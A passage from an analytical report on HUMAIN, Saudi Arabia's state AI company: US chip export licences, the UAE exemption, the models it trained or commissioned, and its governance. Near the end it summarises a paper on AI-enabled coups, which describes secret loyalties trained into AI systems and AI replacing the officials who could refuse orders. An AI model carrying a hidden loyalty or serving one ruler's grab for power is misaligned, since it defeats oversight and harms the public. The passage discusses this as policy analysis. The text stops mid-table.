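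The Rubin chips will be a clearer test. A licence for the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s presumably counts a more powerful chip as more than one GB300. If each Rubin chip counted as two, the 21,000 that HUMAIN wants by August 2027 would count as 42,000, more than the licence allows. HUMAIN therefore probably needs a new or larger approval within months. American officials will be able to add conditions, since HUMAIN will have customers waiting.

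The export rules apply to American companies operating in Saudi Arabia. Amazon's 150,000 chips in Riyadh are more than four times HUMAIN's allowance, so someone will have to get a licence for most of them too.

### Why the UAE can buy chips without licences

On 10 July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into group A:5. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the UAE was the only country in the group outside the international agreements on export controls. Saudi Arabia and Israel were not in the group.

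The change doesn't let everyone in the UAE buy chips. BIS kept the licence requirement and exempted buyers on a list:

- The UAE's government agencies, but not its state-owned corporations.
- G42 and a related company, Core42, until April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati company.

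The Federal Register notice gives the official reasons. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, and BIS praised its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The UAE is also the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and has over $1 trillion invested in the United States. BIS also argued that the UAE has a good export-control system, and BIS keeps an officer there to watch for illicit trade.

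Saudi Arabia can match only part of this. The crown prince raised his country's American investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion in November 2025, but a pledge is worth less to Washington than money already invested. That month the two governments also signed an AI partnership that was supposed to include advanced chips. American officials haven't explained publicly why they left Saudi Arabia out in July. The most likely reasons are that the UAE helped more in the war and had spent longer persuading Washington that it could protect the technology.

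Nothing public suggests that Saudi Arabia had caught up with the UAE by early December 2026. This could hurt HUMAIN even if it gets every licence it asks for. Amazon and xAI are on the UAE list, so they can send chips to Abu Dhabi without asking permission but will probably need it to send the same chips to Riyadh. A customer choosing between the two countries may well prefer the one with less paperwork. The new rule also made the approach harder to reverse from within the government. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that licences for G42 had been contentious, but that the rule left no room for internal debate.

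If Saudi Arabia received the same terms, the Saudi Data and AI Authority could buy chips freely because it is a government agency. HUMAIN couldn't unless BIS listed it by name, because the terms exclude state-owned corporations, even those owned by a friendly government.

### American shareholders as a way to get chips

G42 is already under pressure to change its owners. Its exemption and Core42's expire automatically on 6 April 2027, and if the two firms have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to stay on the list. BIS did not explain what would make either company American. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a law firm's summary (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), gives the deadline as 10 April.

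G42 responded quickly to the rule. Five days after it took effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). In September G42 was in early talks to bring in an American company as majority shareholder, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). G42 was also considering a new company in the United States, and had made no final decision.

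The argument for American shareholders is that they would ease BIS's worry that chips, or the use of them, will end up with Chinese companies. An American owner has to obey American law, has more to lose from breaking it, and is easier to investigate. If G42 sells a majority stake and keeps its access to chips while HUMAIN struggles to get licences, the Saudi government will have a strong reason to consider a similar sale.

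But G42's earlier experience suggests that a minority stake isn't enough. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The US government helped to arrange the deal, which was supposed to clear the way for NVIDIA chips, but both companies later complained that the Commerce Department was slow to approve exports. When approval came in November 2025, G42 got the same allowance as HUMAIN, which PIF then owned outright. At that point, full state ownership had not visibly put HUMAIN at a disadvantage, even compared with a company that had Microsoft as an investor.

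To copy G42, HUMAIN would need American majority owners, which would take much more than listing some shares on Nasdaq. Even if Aramco sold its entire 49% to Americans, PIF would have to sell shares too, and the Saudi state would lose the control it founded HUMAIN to have. Alternatively, a separate company with American majority owners could buy chips for particular data centres while PIF and Aramco kept HUMAIN. Whether BIS would accept that is unknown, but G42's interest in a new American company suggests that G42 is considering something similar.

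HUMAIN could also act mainly as a landlord, supplying the building and electricity while American customers own and operate the chips. If Washington gave Saudi Arabia a list like the UAE's, xAI could fill a HUMAIN site with chips without anyone having to sell HUMAIN shares. The state would keep the company and collect rent, but xAI would decide how the chips were used.

American ownership might also matter less than it seems. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to the July rule partly because, she said, the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a crypto company linked to President Trump. If personal and diplomatic relations decide who gets chips, the crown prince's relationship with Trump could help HUMAIN more than an American shareholder would. That advantage would also be less durable, because a new president could take a different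 view.

### China, and the November 2026 rule

The American case for selling chips to the Gulf is partly commercial and partly about China. The Commerce Department argued that the November 2025 approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance" and promised to keep exporting American AI technology to allies. Soliman adds that the two approvals set a precedent. On this view, officials can reuse the legal process for 35,000 chips to approve much larger numbers, and other countries can build on American technology under the same rules instead of turning to Chinese suppliers.

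Critics worry that the chips will help China anyway. Somebody could smuggle them there, or a Chinese company could rent them over the internet. Kahn reports that some national-security experts have raised this concern about HUMAIN specifically, because Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology. They also point to Saudi companies such as Aramco, which has talked openly about using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Aramco owned none of HUMAIN when Kahn wrote, but it now owns almost half. Using a Chinese model doesn't give China any chips, however, so this is weaker evidence of diversion than having a Chinese customer would be.

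The Saudis have responded with guarantees. Amin's promise never to buy from Huawei keeps Chinese equipment away from American chips. But the promise covers only HUMAIN's suppliers, and the critics are at least as worried about its customers.

A scandal at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, gave those critics more influence. Megaspeed had bought more than $4 billion worth of NVIDIA chips and is accused of helping to send hundreds of thousands of processors to China, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Huang resigned from NVIDIA in November 2026 over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. BIS issued a rule days later, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response.

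The November rule deals mainly with renting chips. BIS already controlled direct sales of chips to Chinese companies abroad, and in May BIS (2026) issued guidance telling exporters to keep applying for licences for those sales. But a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips from a data centre in Southeast Asia. Under the new rule, exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China or other D:5 countries.

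"Significant" means 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, or roughly 750 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. Operators must check that people from the embargoed countries don't control their customers. The rule takes effect 90 days after 16 November, in mid-February 2027, and existing operators then have another 90 days to get their licences.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Saudi Arabia isn't on that list, but it already had a licence requirement, so its absence doesn't indicate special trust.

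News reports differ on the scope of the rule's main part. The summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centres in countries under an arms embargo, which would leave out Saudi Arabia. Inquisitr describes a worldwide rule that depends on where the customers come from. Inquisitr's reading fits the rule's purpose much better, because BIS wanted to stop companies avoiding the controls "through remote computing arrangements", and the data centres that worried it were in Southeast Asia.

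On that reading, the rule can apply to HUMAIN but will affect it only if HUMAIN serves Chinese companies on a large scale. The threshold is low relative to HUMAIN's plans. Its newest chips are several times as powerful as an H100, so renting a few hundred of them to a Chinese customer could be enough to meet it. Running a Chinese-built model for Saudi users wouldn't count, because the customer would be Saudi.

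HUMAIN has announced no large Chinese customer, so it shouldn't lose any publicly known business because of the rule. But it would have a stronger position in negotiations with American and Chinese developers if it could rent to both. HUMAIN would now need American permission to rent to Chinese developers, and just asking would probably endanger its chip supply.

The rule also showed how quickly American policy can change. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, and Axios had reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted such limits. HUMAIN therefore can't assume that a promise from the Commerce Department, which has been the part of the government friendliest to Gulf chip sales, will settle the matter.

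### How independent HUMAIN is

This evidence fits well with the view that state ownership brings little independence. American officials might influence HUMAIN's equipment, customers and shareholders. They have clearly affected its equipment, through the Huawei promise, and have now limited which customers it can take. They are not known to have demanded a change in its shareholders, but they have put that pressure on G42. HUMAIN is also not known to have refused an important American condition and still got enough good chips.

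This doesn't mean state ownership causes the dependence, because a private Saudi company would need the same licences. It would also have struggled to get one approved during a royal visit to Washington. The link to the crown prince probably helped HUMAIN get its first 35,000 chips, but it hasn't yet brought the much larger supply that HUMAIN's plans require, or the terms that the UAE won.

American control has limits too. Officials can refuse the next shipment much more easily than they can take back chips already in Riyadh, and HUMAIN could keep running those for years. Refusing shipments would also hurt NVIDIA, AMD and xAI, which all want HUMAIN's business. Saudi Arabia could eventually turn to Chinese chips, but it would give up its American partners.

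In practice, the Saudi state decides where HUMAIN builds and how much it spends, while the US government decides how many advanced chips it gets. American customers will decide what to run on a large share of those chips. A licence for the Rubin chips, which HUMAIN needs by the summer of 2027, would make this dependence on the United States easier to accept. If Washington asks for American shareholders in return, the Saudi government will have to choose between giving up part of its ownership and going without the chips.

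## HUMAIN's models and who trains them

HUMAIN's strongest Arabic model is probably humain-m3, which the Chinese company MiniMax made for it in 2026. Saudi researchers trained the earlier ALLaM models, but those were much smaller, and most started from Meta's Llama-2. HUMAIN has not yet trained a frontier model of its own.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Who trained it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
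| ALLaM, three versions | 2024 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | SDAIA, the government's AI agency | Llama-2 |
| ALLaM, a second small version | 2024 | 7 billion | SDAIA | From scratch |
| ALLaM 34B | August 2025 | 34 billion | SDAIA's model team, which moved to HUMAIN | Probably from scratch |
| humain-m3 | September 2026 | 428 billion | MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 |
| "World's largest open-weight model" | Promised for December 2026 | 3 trillion | Probably Moonshot AI, a Chinese company | Probably Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro |

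### How SDAIA built ALLaM

To adapt Llama-2, SDAIA's team first had to change how the model splits text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that it processes. Llama-2 had few Arabic tokens, so it often split Arabic words into single letters. Suppose it needed five tokens for a typical Arabic word and a vocabulary with more Arabic tokens needed only two. The 4,096 tokens that Llama-2 can process at once would then hold about 2,000 words instead of 800, and the model would write an answer in less than half as many steps.

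Bari and colleagues built an Arabic vocabulary and added to Llama-2 the tokens it lacked. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the new tokens had none. The team started each one with the average of the lists for the pieces Llama-2 would have split it into. The Arabic word for book, *kitab*, has four letters, so if Llama-2 split it letter by letter, the new token would start as the average of the four letters' lists. The model learned Arabic much faster this way than when the new tokens started with random numbers.

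The two smaller models were then trained on another 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English, and the largest on 600 billion. Meta had already trained Llama-2 on 2 trillion tokens, so measured in tokens, it did about 63% of the training for the smaller models and 77% for the largest.

A model that learns a new language can lose some of its old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The team chose its mixture of 45% Arabic and 55% English after short trials of six different ratios, and found that machine-translated Arabic text also reduced forgetting. The smaller models got worse on one test of English understanding as they learned Arabic, while the 70-billion-parameter model improved in both languages.

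The team trained one model from scratch, first on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on the same 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed text. It did better than the adapted Llama-2 of the same size. So by 2024 a Saudi government agency could train a respectable small model without starting from Meta's parameters.

Finally, the team turned the models into assistants. They trained them on roughly 6 million examples of instructions and responses, having discarded half of an earlier collection and found that this barely affected the scores. They then used direct preference optimization, which takes prompts that each have a good and a bad response and trains the model to make the good one more likely relative to the bad. People checked the good responses, and the prompts covered subjects such as religion, Middle Eastern culture, human rights and illegal activities. The team collected 25,854 examples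 and expanded them to about 245,000 by having the model generate more bad responses. In early trials, errors in as few as 0.1% of the examples noticeably harmed the model.

State ownership probably helped most with the data. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of national AI models, reports that more than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped compile it. A private company would have struggled to get that many public bodies to cooperate. Even so, the team had only 270 billion tokens of text that people had originally written or spoken in Arabic.

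### How good ALLaM was

The table gives three of the results that Bari and colleagues published in 2024 for the largest ALLaM and two Meta models of the same size. The first column covers a translated test of general knowledge, and the second covers a test that uses questions from Saudi national exams.

| Model | Arabic knowledge (%) | Saudi exams (%) | English knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 32.9 | 30.6 | 61.2 |
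| ALLaM 70B | 62.2 | 78.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 60.1 | 71.4 | 78.4 |

SDAIA's training roughly doubled Llama-2's score on the first Arabic test and raised its exam scores even more. But Llama-3, Meta's next general-purpose model, came within about two points of ALLaM on the first test without SDAIA's training. An adapted model's lead can therefore disappear quickly, and its developer has to repeat the work on a newer base model.

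People who compared the models' Arabic answers liked GPT-4's best. The 13-billion-parameter ALLaM came second, about level with a much larger model from Cohere. That was a good result for a small team, though GPT-4 was already more than a year old.

Less is publicly known about ALLaM 34B, which HUMAIN launched in August 2025. Arabic Agentic AI, an anonymous website, reports that the model has its own Arabic vocabulary and that its makers chose its size to match 70-billion-parameter models with about half the computation. Amin told Martin that ALLaM did "relatively well" and that his team learned from it how the transformer, the standard design for language models, works.

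### humain-m3

HUMAIN announced its next big Arabic model, humain-m3, on 3 September 2026 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. The title of its press release includes the words "Developed by MiniMax" (HUMAIN, 2026). The text, which GDN Online carried, describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax" and mentions ALLaM separately, among HUMAIN's own models.

Other accounts describe the division of work differently. LLM Reference's *HUMAIN M3*, a database entry, credits HUMAIN with the Arabic post-training, the tuning that follows the main training. China's state news agency Xinhua, as republished by Sina (2026), reported that HUMAIN had commissioned a Chinese company to develop the model. The press release is the best evidence, because HUMAIN had good reason to claim the credit if its own staff had done the work.

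MiniMax had released the underlying model, MiniMax-M3, in June. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it has many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. MiniMax gives its size as about 428 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time. The Arabic version is the same size. MiniMax trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of text originally in Arabic, nearly four times as much as SDAIA had in 2024. HUMAIN did not say who collected the text, so the Saudi contribution may have been larger than the release's title implies.

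HUMAIN probably had enough chips to do this training itself. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so training 23 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. The chips that trained the first ALLaM models each performed about 150 trillion operations a second, so 1,024 of them would need about ten days. The actual time would be longer, because mixture-of-experts models use chips less efficiently and MiniMax probably added other text to prevent forgetting. But HUMAIN could have managed even two months of training, since Amin said it had used about 4,000 chips for ALLaM.

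People who knew how to do it were probably harder to find. MiniMax also had an advantage over any outside team because it knew exactly what data M3 had already been trained on. SDAIA's researchers had to guess how much more English web text would help Llama-2.

HUMAIN tested humain-m3 on seven public Arabic benchmarks and published the results. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial site, reports that the model came first on five of them and averaged 89.37%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 87.34%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 87.30%, and the original M3 80.34%. The Arabic training therefore removed almost half of M3's errors, and the finished model made about 16% fewer errors than Opus 5.

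That is an achievement for three months' work, but the lead is narrow. HUMAIN did not name an outside group that ran the tests, and the scores in Wallstreetcn's article don't include Claude Fable 5, which was then a stronger model than Opus 5. The questions were also public, so some may have been in the trillion tokens of training text. For this reason, Bari and colleagues had put special weight on tests that came out after they finished training, or that the training team had never seen.

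For now, developers can try humain-m3 on HUMAIN Node, the company's platform for renting access to models. HUMAIN planned to publish the weights in October, after safety training, under the MiniMax Community License. LLM Reference listed them as unreleased a few days after the launch, and HUMAIN doesn't seem to have released them since. MiniMax, the model's Chinese developer, wrote the licence and so set the terms on which others may use a model ordered by the Saudi state's company.

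### Reactions to the MiniMax deal

Amin presented humain-m3 as an investment in Arabic, which hundreds of millions of people speak but the best models serve poorly. Chinese commentators were more interested in the business model. In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology think tank, said that Chinese companies used to sell finished chatbots and office assistants abroad, whereas MiniMax had supplied the foundation for another country's model. MiniMax's shares rose as much as 11.3% the next morning but closed up only 1.8%, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*. Yicai also called humain-m3 the first large language model designed specifically for Arabic, but the first such model came out several years earlier.

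Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) described the deal as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while also pursuing American partnerships. No American official seems to have objected publicly. Amin's promise to Washington was about Huawei's equipment and doesn't cover Chinese models. However, HUMAIN has not disclosed where MiniMax trained the model. If MiniMax used American chips in Saudi Arabia, similar work on a larger scale could now need a US licence.

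### The 3-trillion-parameter model

On 11 November 2026 Amin promised that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. Alhamawi reported this alongside another promise, that HUMAIN would own its "entire stack" and engineer, build and operate it in the kingdom. A reader could easily conclude that HUMAIN had trained the model.

It is much more likely to be Kimi K3 or a version of it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced K3 in July with 2.8 trillion parameters and described it as the world's largest open-weight system (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). The company released the full system later that month (Guangming Online, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026). The weights of an improved version, Kimi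 K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November, a week before Amin spoke. K3.1 Pro also has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at a time, according to an AI-written blog post (Hermes, *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label*, 2026).

Kimi fits both the size and the superlative, if Amin rounded up. HUMAIN has also hosted other developers' models before, and it celebrated the arrival of OpenAI's open-weight models in the kingdom in much the same way. Putting Kimi on Saudi servers would be fairly easy. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes, so ten chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each could hold a copy.

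HUMAIN could have made a new model with Reflection AI or Mistral, the American and French developers it works with. But in September Amin told Martin that nobody in the Middle East could claim to have built a state-of-the-art frontier model, which would be an odd thing to say three months before releasing one. By early December HUMAIN had not publicly named the model or, as far as is known, made it available.

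Amin's speech at LEAP in August makes it clearer what he means by the "entire stack". He listed the data centres, the chips, the models and a "model library", according to Arab News' *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships* (2026). HUMAIN can own all of these in the sense that it owns the buildings and servers and has copies of the models. It doesn't own the chip designs, and it would be using Kimi or humain-m3 under another company's licence. Amin once gave a stricter standard, that sovereignty comes from owning the architecture and the intellectual property. By that standard, HUMAIN would own only part of its stack, mainly ALLaM and some of the software.

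### Distance from the frontier

HUMAIN's distance from the frontier depends on whether the models it downloads count as its own. If they do, it is close. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that Moonshot reported in July, according to Cui (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The leading American developers have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the July ranking is only a rough guide to the current gap.

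The model that HUMAIN commissioned, humain-m3, is harder to rank. In September it scored slightly higher than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Arabic tests, but nobody has published a comparison with the newer American models. HUMAIN's announcement gave only Arabic results, so humain-m3's ability in coding or mathematics is best judged from the original M3, allowing for any ability lost during the Arabic training. MiniMax advertises M3 as frontier-level at coding. But before that training, M3 scored about seven points below Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arabic, and it has less than a sixth of Kimi K3's parameters.

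ALLaM 34B, the latest model that Saudi staff are known to have trained, is far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 80 times as many total parameters and three times as many active per token. ALLaM 34B is also more than a year old.

### What HUMAIN sells with the models

HUMAIN Chat is the product most ordinary users would see. According to Ata's *Saudi Arabia launches Humain Chat, its most advanced Arabic AI*, it runs on ALLaM 34B and launched in Saudi Arabia as a website and phone app, with plans to launch in other countries. Users can speak to it in several Arabic dialects, switch between Arabic and English, and have it search the web (Arab Times, *Saudi-backed Humain rolls out Arabic-focused AI platform*, 2025). ALLaM also powers an AI laptop, the HUMAIN Horizon Pro.

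HUMAIN ONE is a product for businesses that closely resembles the earlier HUMAIN OS. It identifies which of a company's systems a request needs and completes the task there. Inc. Arabia describes this as a way to avoid moving between many tools. In May 2026 HUMAIN expanded its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to sell HUMAIN ONE in other countries.

These products can also run on models from other companies. Since November 2025 HUMAIN has offered Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, through HUMAIN ONE under an agreement covering government and business, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN building national AI orchestration platform*. The same article lists ALLaM, Grok, the Chinese model DeepSeek (which Aramco Digital runs in Dammam) and a planned Cohere model as the four frontier models in the kingdom's national infrastructure. ALLaM is the only one of the four that Saudis trained, and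 it is a stretch to call it a frontier model in late 2026.

There seem to be no reliable public user numbers for HUMAIN Chat or HUMAIN ONE. That matters because selling applications could be a good business even if other companies train the models. If a Saudi ministry has built its daily work around HUMAIN ONE, HUMAIN can replace Grok with a better model and keep the customer. But most Saudis can also use ChatGPT or Gemini, so HUMAIN has to give them a reason to switch to HUMAIN Chat.

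### Should HUMAIN learn to train its own?

There is a strong case for commissioning and adapting models, because a developer that starts from scratch has to pay for general abilities, such as coding and reasoning, that others already give away. A Saudi company can add more by working on Arabic dialects, the religious and legal context, and the mixture of Arabic and English that people use in messages, which foreign developers have less reason to learn. Wallstreetcn makes this argument and supports it with K-BrowseComp, a Korean test in which models had to search Korean websites and check what they found. The best models scored only 30–46% on the human-verified questions.

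Adapting an existing model is also faster than training one from scratch. SDAIA's adapted Llama-2 reached IBM's customers about ten months after Meta released the original. MiniMax delivered humain-m3 three months after M3. If the best open-weight models keep improving, HUMAIN can order a new Arabic version every few months, while a team training from scratch might spend a year on a model that is outdated on arrival.

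Many governments have come to the same conclusion. The Center for a New American Security counted 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to Wallstreetcn, and the number that train an open-weight model locally had more than doubled since the end of 2024. Governments got another reason in June, when the United States forced Anthropic to suspend access to its new Fable model days after release. Customers abroad waited almost three weeks to regain access, which they would not have lost with a downloaded model.

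The main drawback is that engineers learn to train large models by doing it, and it was MiniMax's engineers who learned what goes wrong when training a 428-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of Arabic. HUMAIN received the resulting model. In 2024 a Saudi team chose the data mixture, ran the training and published its mistakes. HUMAIN had far more money and better chips in 2026 but gave the equivalent job to a foreign company, so the Saudi share of the technical work on its most ambitious Arabic model seems to have fallen.

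This will matter more if companies stop releasing open models. Guangming Online reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Their developers publish the weights partly to win foreign customers and could stop once they have enough, or the Chinese government could tell them to stop. HUMAIN would then have to improve its old copies itself, and it might not have the staff.

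Amin is aware of the problem, and the partnership with Reflection AI is partly meant to train his team. Mistral has announced a collaboration with HUMAIN worth hundreds of millions of euros. The two companies plan to develop frontier models that work well in Arabic, starting with cybersecurity and voice. These agreements are a better answer than humain-m3 if Saudi engineers do much of the model training. But they could turn out like the MiniMax deal, with HUMAIN paying and a partner doing the difficult work.

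A sensible compromise would be to buy the best available model for customers and keep a smaller training programme at home. The calculation for humain-m3 suggests that HUMAIN has enough computing capacity for this, since the next Arabic adaptation would occupy a few thousand chips for weeks. HUMAIN's first attempt might well be worse than MiniMax's, but it could use the MiniMax version in the meantime.

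The view that HUMAIN is too far from the frontier to tell us much about AGI is mostly right about its models. Its best models start from other developers' work, and its own staff have not trained anything close to the best. State ownership isn't obviously to blame, because a private Saudi company would have faced the same shortage of researchers, but the state's money hasn't solved the problem either. MiniMax and Moonshot got much closer to the frontier even though the United States restricts their access to chips, which suggests that experienced people matter more than HUMAIN's advantages in land and electricity.

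The MiniMax deal also weakens one reason for a government to own an AI developer. Saudi Arabia wanted a model that was excellent in Arabic and could run on Saudi soil, and it got one in three months from a company it didn't need to own shares in. A contract like this may be enough for a government that mainly wants good public services in its own language, but it can't give a government control of the most powerful AI in the world, because the leading developers don't publish the weights of their best models.

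## Who can hold HUMAIN to account

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman heads the Saudi government, chairs PIF and has chaired HUMAIN since its launch. If HUMAIN wasted public money or used its models to harm people, most of the officials with formal power to stop it would answer to him. Whether state ownership is desirable therefore depends on who else can find out what the company is doing, and on what they could do about it.

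### The people who control HUMAIN

The fullest public account of HUMAIN's board is Vanderbilt's investment commentary *Humain stock, careers, ownership, and investability*, which used the company's own leadership page from May 2026. The crown prince was chairman, and the other directors had links to PIF, economic planning, the communications ministry, the data authority SDAIA, Aramco and the PIF-owned investment company Sanabil. Vanderbilt calls the board unusually state-heavy even for a Saudi national champion and mentions no director from outside the state.

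HUMAIN doesn't seem to have announced a new board since Aramco bought a 49% stake in the company in November 2026. The crown prince is probably still chairman, though Aramco may have gained seats.

Aramco owns 49% of HUMAIN but may be only a limited check on PIF, the other owner. A shareholder of that size would normally see the accounts, appoint several directors and be able to object to a bad plan. But PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, has also chaired Aramco since 2019, according to his biography in Reliance Industries' *Board of Director*, so he would be a senior figure on both sides of any dispute between the owners. Aramco has its own executives and answers to some private shareholders, so it might still refuse to overpay HUMAIN for computing, but it is much less likely to resist something the crown prince wants.

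PIF's board can't easily resist the crown prince, who chairs it, either. *Saudi Public Investment Fund is ultimately controlled by King Salman*, an article by the Saudi human rights group ALQST, describes an October 2022 podcast interview in which Al-Rumayyan explained how the board settles disagreements. If the majority decides something that the chairman opposes, the king, who is the chairman's father, can overrule the majority. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that the crown prince has gone straight to the king when the board opposed him, but that this may rarely be necessary because many of the directors are his close confidants. Al-Rumayyan's account is especially good evidence because he runs the fund and had no reason to make its board look weak.

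### Owner, customer and regulator

Many parts of the Saudi state deal with HUMAIN, and several of them have more than one role.

| State body | Role at HUMAIN | Wider role |
|---|---|---|
| PIF | Owns 51% | Invests to develop the economy |
| Aramco | Owns 49% and plans to be a customer | Produces most of the state's oil income |
| Communications ministry | Partner, with a link to a board seat | Sets digital policy |
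| SDAIA | Created ALLaM, with a link to a board seat | Supervises the data protection law |
| National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) | Lender | Finances infrastructure, with the economy minister as chair |
| Ministry of Commerce | Customer | Administers company law |
| Insurance Authority | Partner and possible customer | Regulates insurers |

The communications ministry's agreement with HUMAIN, signed on 1 September 2026, combines several of these roles. According to the ministry, the two sides will look for investment partners and develop products that meet the needs of government bodies. The ministry will also help HUMAIN coordinate with the agencies whose cooperation its data centres need. The agreement is also meant to help develop the sector's "regulatory and operational environment". This brings HUMAIN close to the officials who write the rules, though it doesn't let the company write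 them itself.

Governments often promote industries that they also regulate, and the ministry also deals with other companies. Its minister recently met the heads of Microsoft and of Amazon's cloud business. With HUMAIN, though, the state would lose money if a strict rule hurt the company, and would gain if a rule hurt its competitors. An official who was strict with HUMAIN would also be opposing a company that the prime minister chairs.

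A day earlier, HUMAIN signed an agreement with the country's insurance regulator. The Insurance Authority (2026) announced that the two would "enable secure access to insurance sector data" and to HUMAIN's products. Insurance records can include details of people's illnesses, accidents and finances. The authority promised high standards of data protection but did not say which records the agreement covers, whether HUMAIN would see names, or whether it could train models on the records.

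SDAIA supervises the data protection law, so it is the obvious body to ask about this. But many of HUMAIN's model developers came from SDAIA, including HUMAIN's deputy chief executive, Al-Onaizan, who led more than 600 scientists and engineers there, according to Constellation Research's *Yaser Al-Onalzan*. A complaint about HUMAIN would therefore go to people who used to work with its managers. SDAIA may well enforce the law properly, but an outsider has no good way to tell.

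### The case for concern

Human Rights Watch makes the most serious case against how PIF runs companies. Its *Saudi Arabia* (2024) summarises the organisation's 95-page report on the fund. The report is based on Saudi laws and court documents, company records, documents from Canadian and US court cases, and interviews with activists, lawyers and others. Its central finding is that one person effectively controls Saudi Arabia's oil wealth and uses it in a "largely arbitrary and highly personalized manner".

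Two of the findings are particularly relevant to HUMAIN. First, the state transferred Sky Prime Aviation to PIF during the crown prince's 2017 "anti-corruption" crackdown. The company owned the two planes that Saudi agents used to travel to Istanbul in 2018, where they murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Second, Saudi authorities forcibly evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe from the area planned for NEOM, the PIF development where HUMAIN is now building its Oxagon data centre. The authorities killed one resident who protested, and courts sentenced two others to 50 years in prison and three to death for resisting.

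Human Rights Watch looks for abuses because it campaigns against them, and it published the report six months before HUMAIN existed. Owning a plane also doesn't prove that PIF's managers knew what the passengers planned. But the case shows that Saudi security services have used a PIF company's property for a terrible crime. A popular chatbot's records could be even more useful to those services than a plane.

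*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues more generally that AI could remove one of the oldest limits on rulers, their need for other people's help. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power by force has always needed many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse, leak the plan or change sides. If AI systems become able to do most of their work, a small group could manage without them.

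The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a system that other people then use and trust. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. Its proposed defences include rules about what AI systems may help with, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems so they can check one another.

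The danger in Saudi Arabia is that AI would make the crown prince's power more permanent, since he doesn't need a coup to gain it. He still depends on police officers, judges and clerks, and their reluctance to follow some orders probably restrains him a little. AI that did their jobs could remove that restraint. The defences the paper proposes would also be weak at a company like HUMAIN, because he could set the rules, choose the auditors and decide who gets access.

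This argument is much stronger for a state that owns a frontier developer than for HUMAIN as it is now. ALLaM could not replace a police force, and there is no public evidence that HUMAIN has tried to build a system that could. A Saudi ministry could also download a strong open-weight model and run it without HUMAIN. But HUMAIN makes it easier for the government to use such models, because it has the chips and engineers to run them for every ministry.

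Open-weight models also remove a possible check. An American developer that sells access to a closed model can cut off a customer who uses it to track dissidents. Nobody can cut off HUMAIN once it has the weights on its own servers, so the independence that Amin values in open models would also protect the Saudi government if it abused them.

### Politicians and investment funds

Concentrated power can lead to poor investment as well as abuse. The best statistical evidence on poor investment comes from *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013). The paper covers 2,662 investments that 29 sovereign funds made between 1984 and 2007, and compares funds that had politicians involved in their management with funds that didn't.

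| | Politicians involved | No politicians | Outside managers involved | No outside managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
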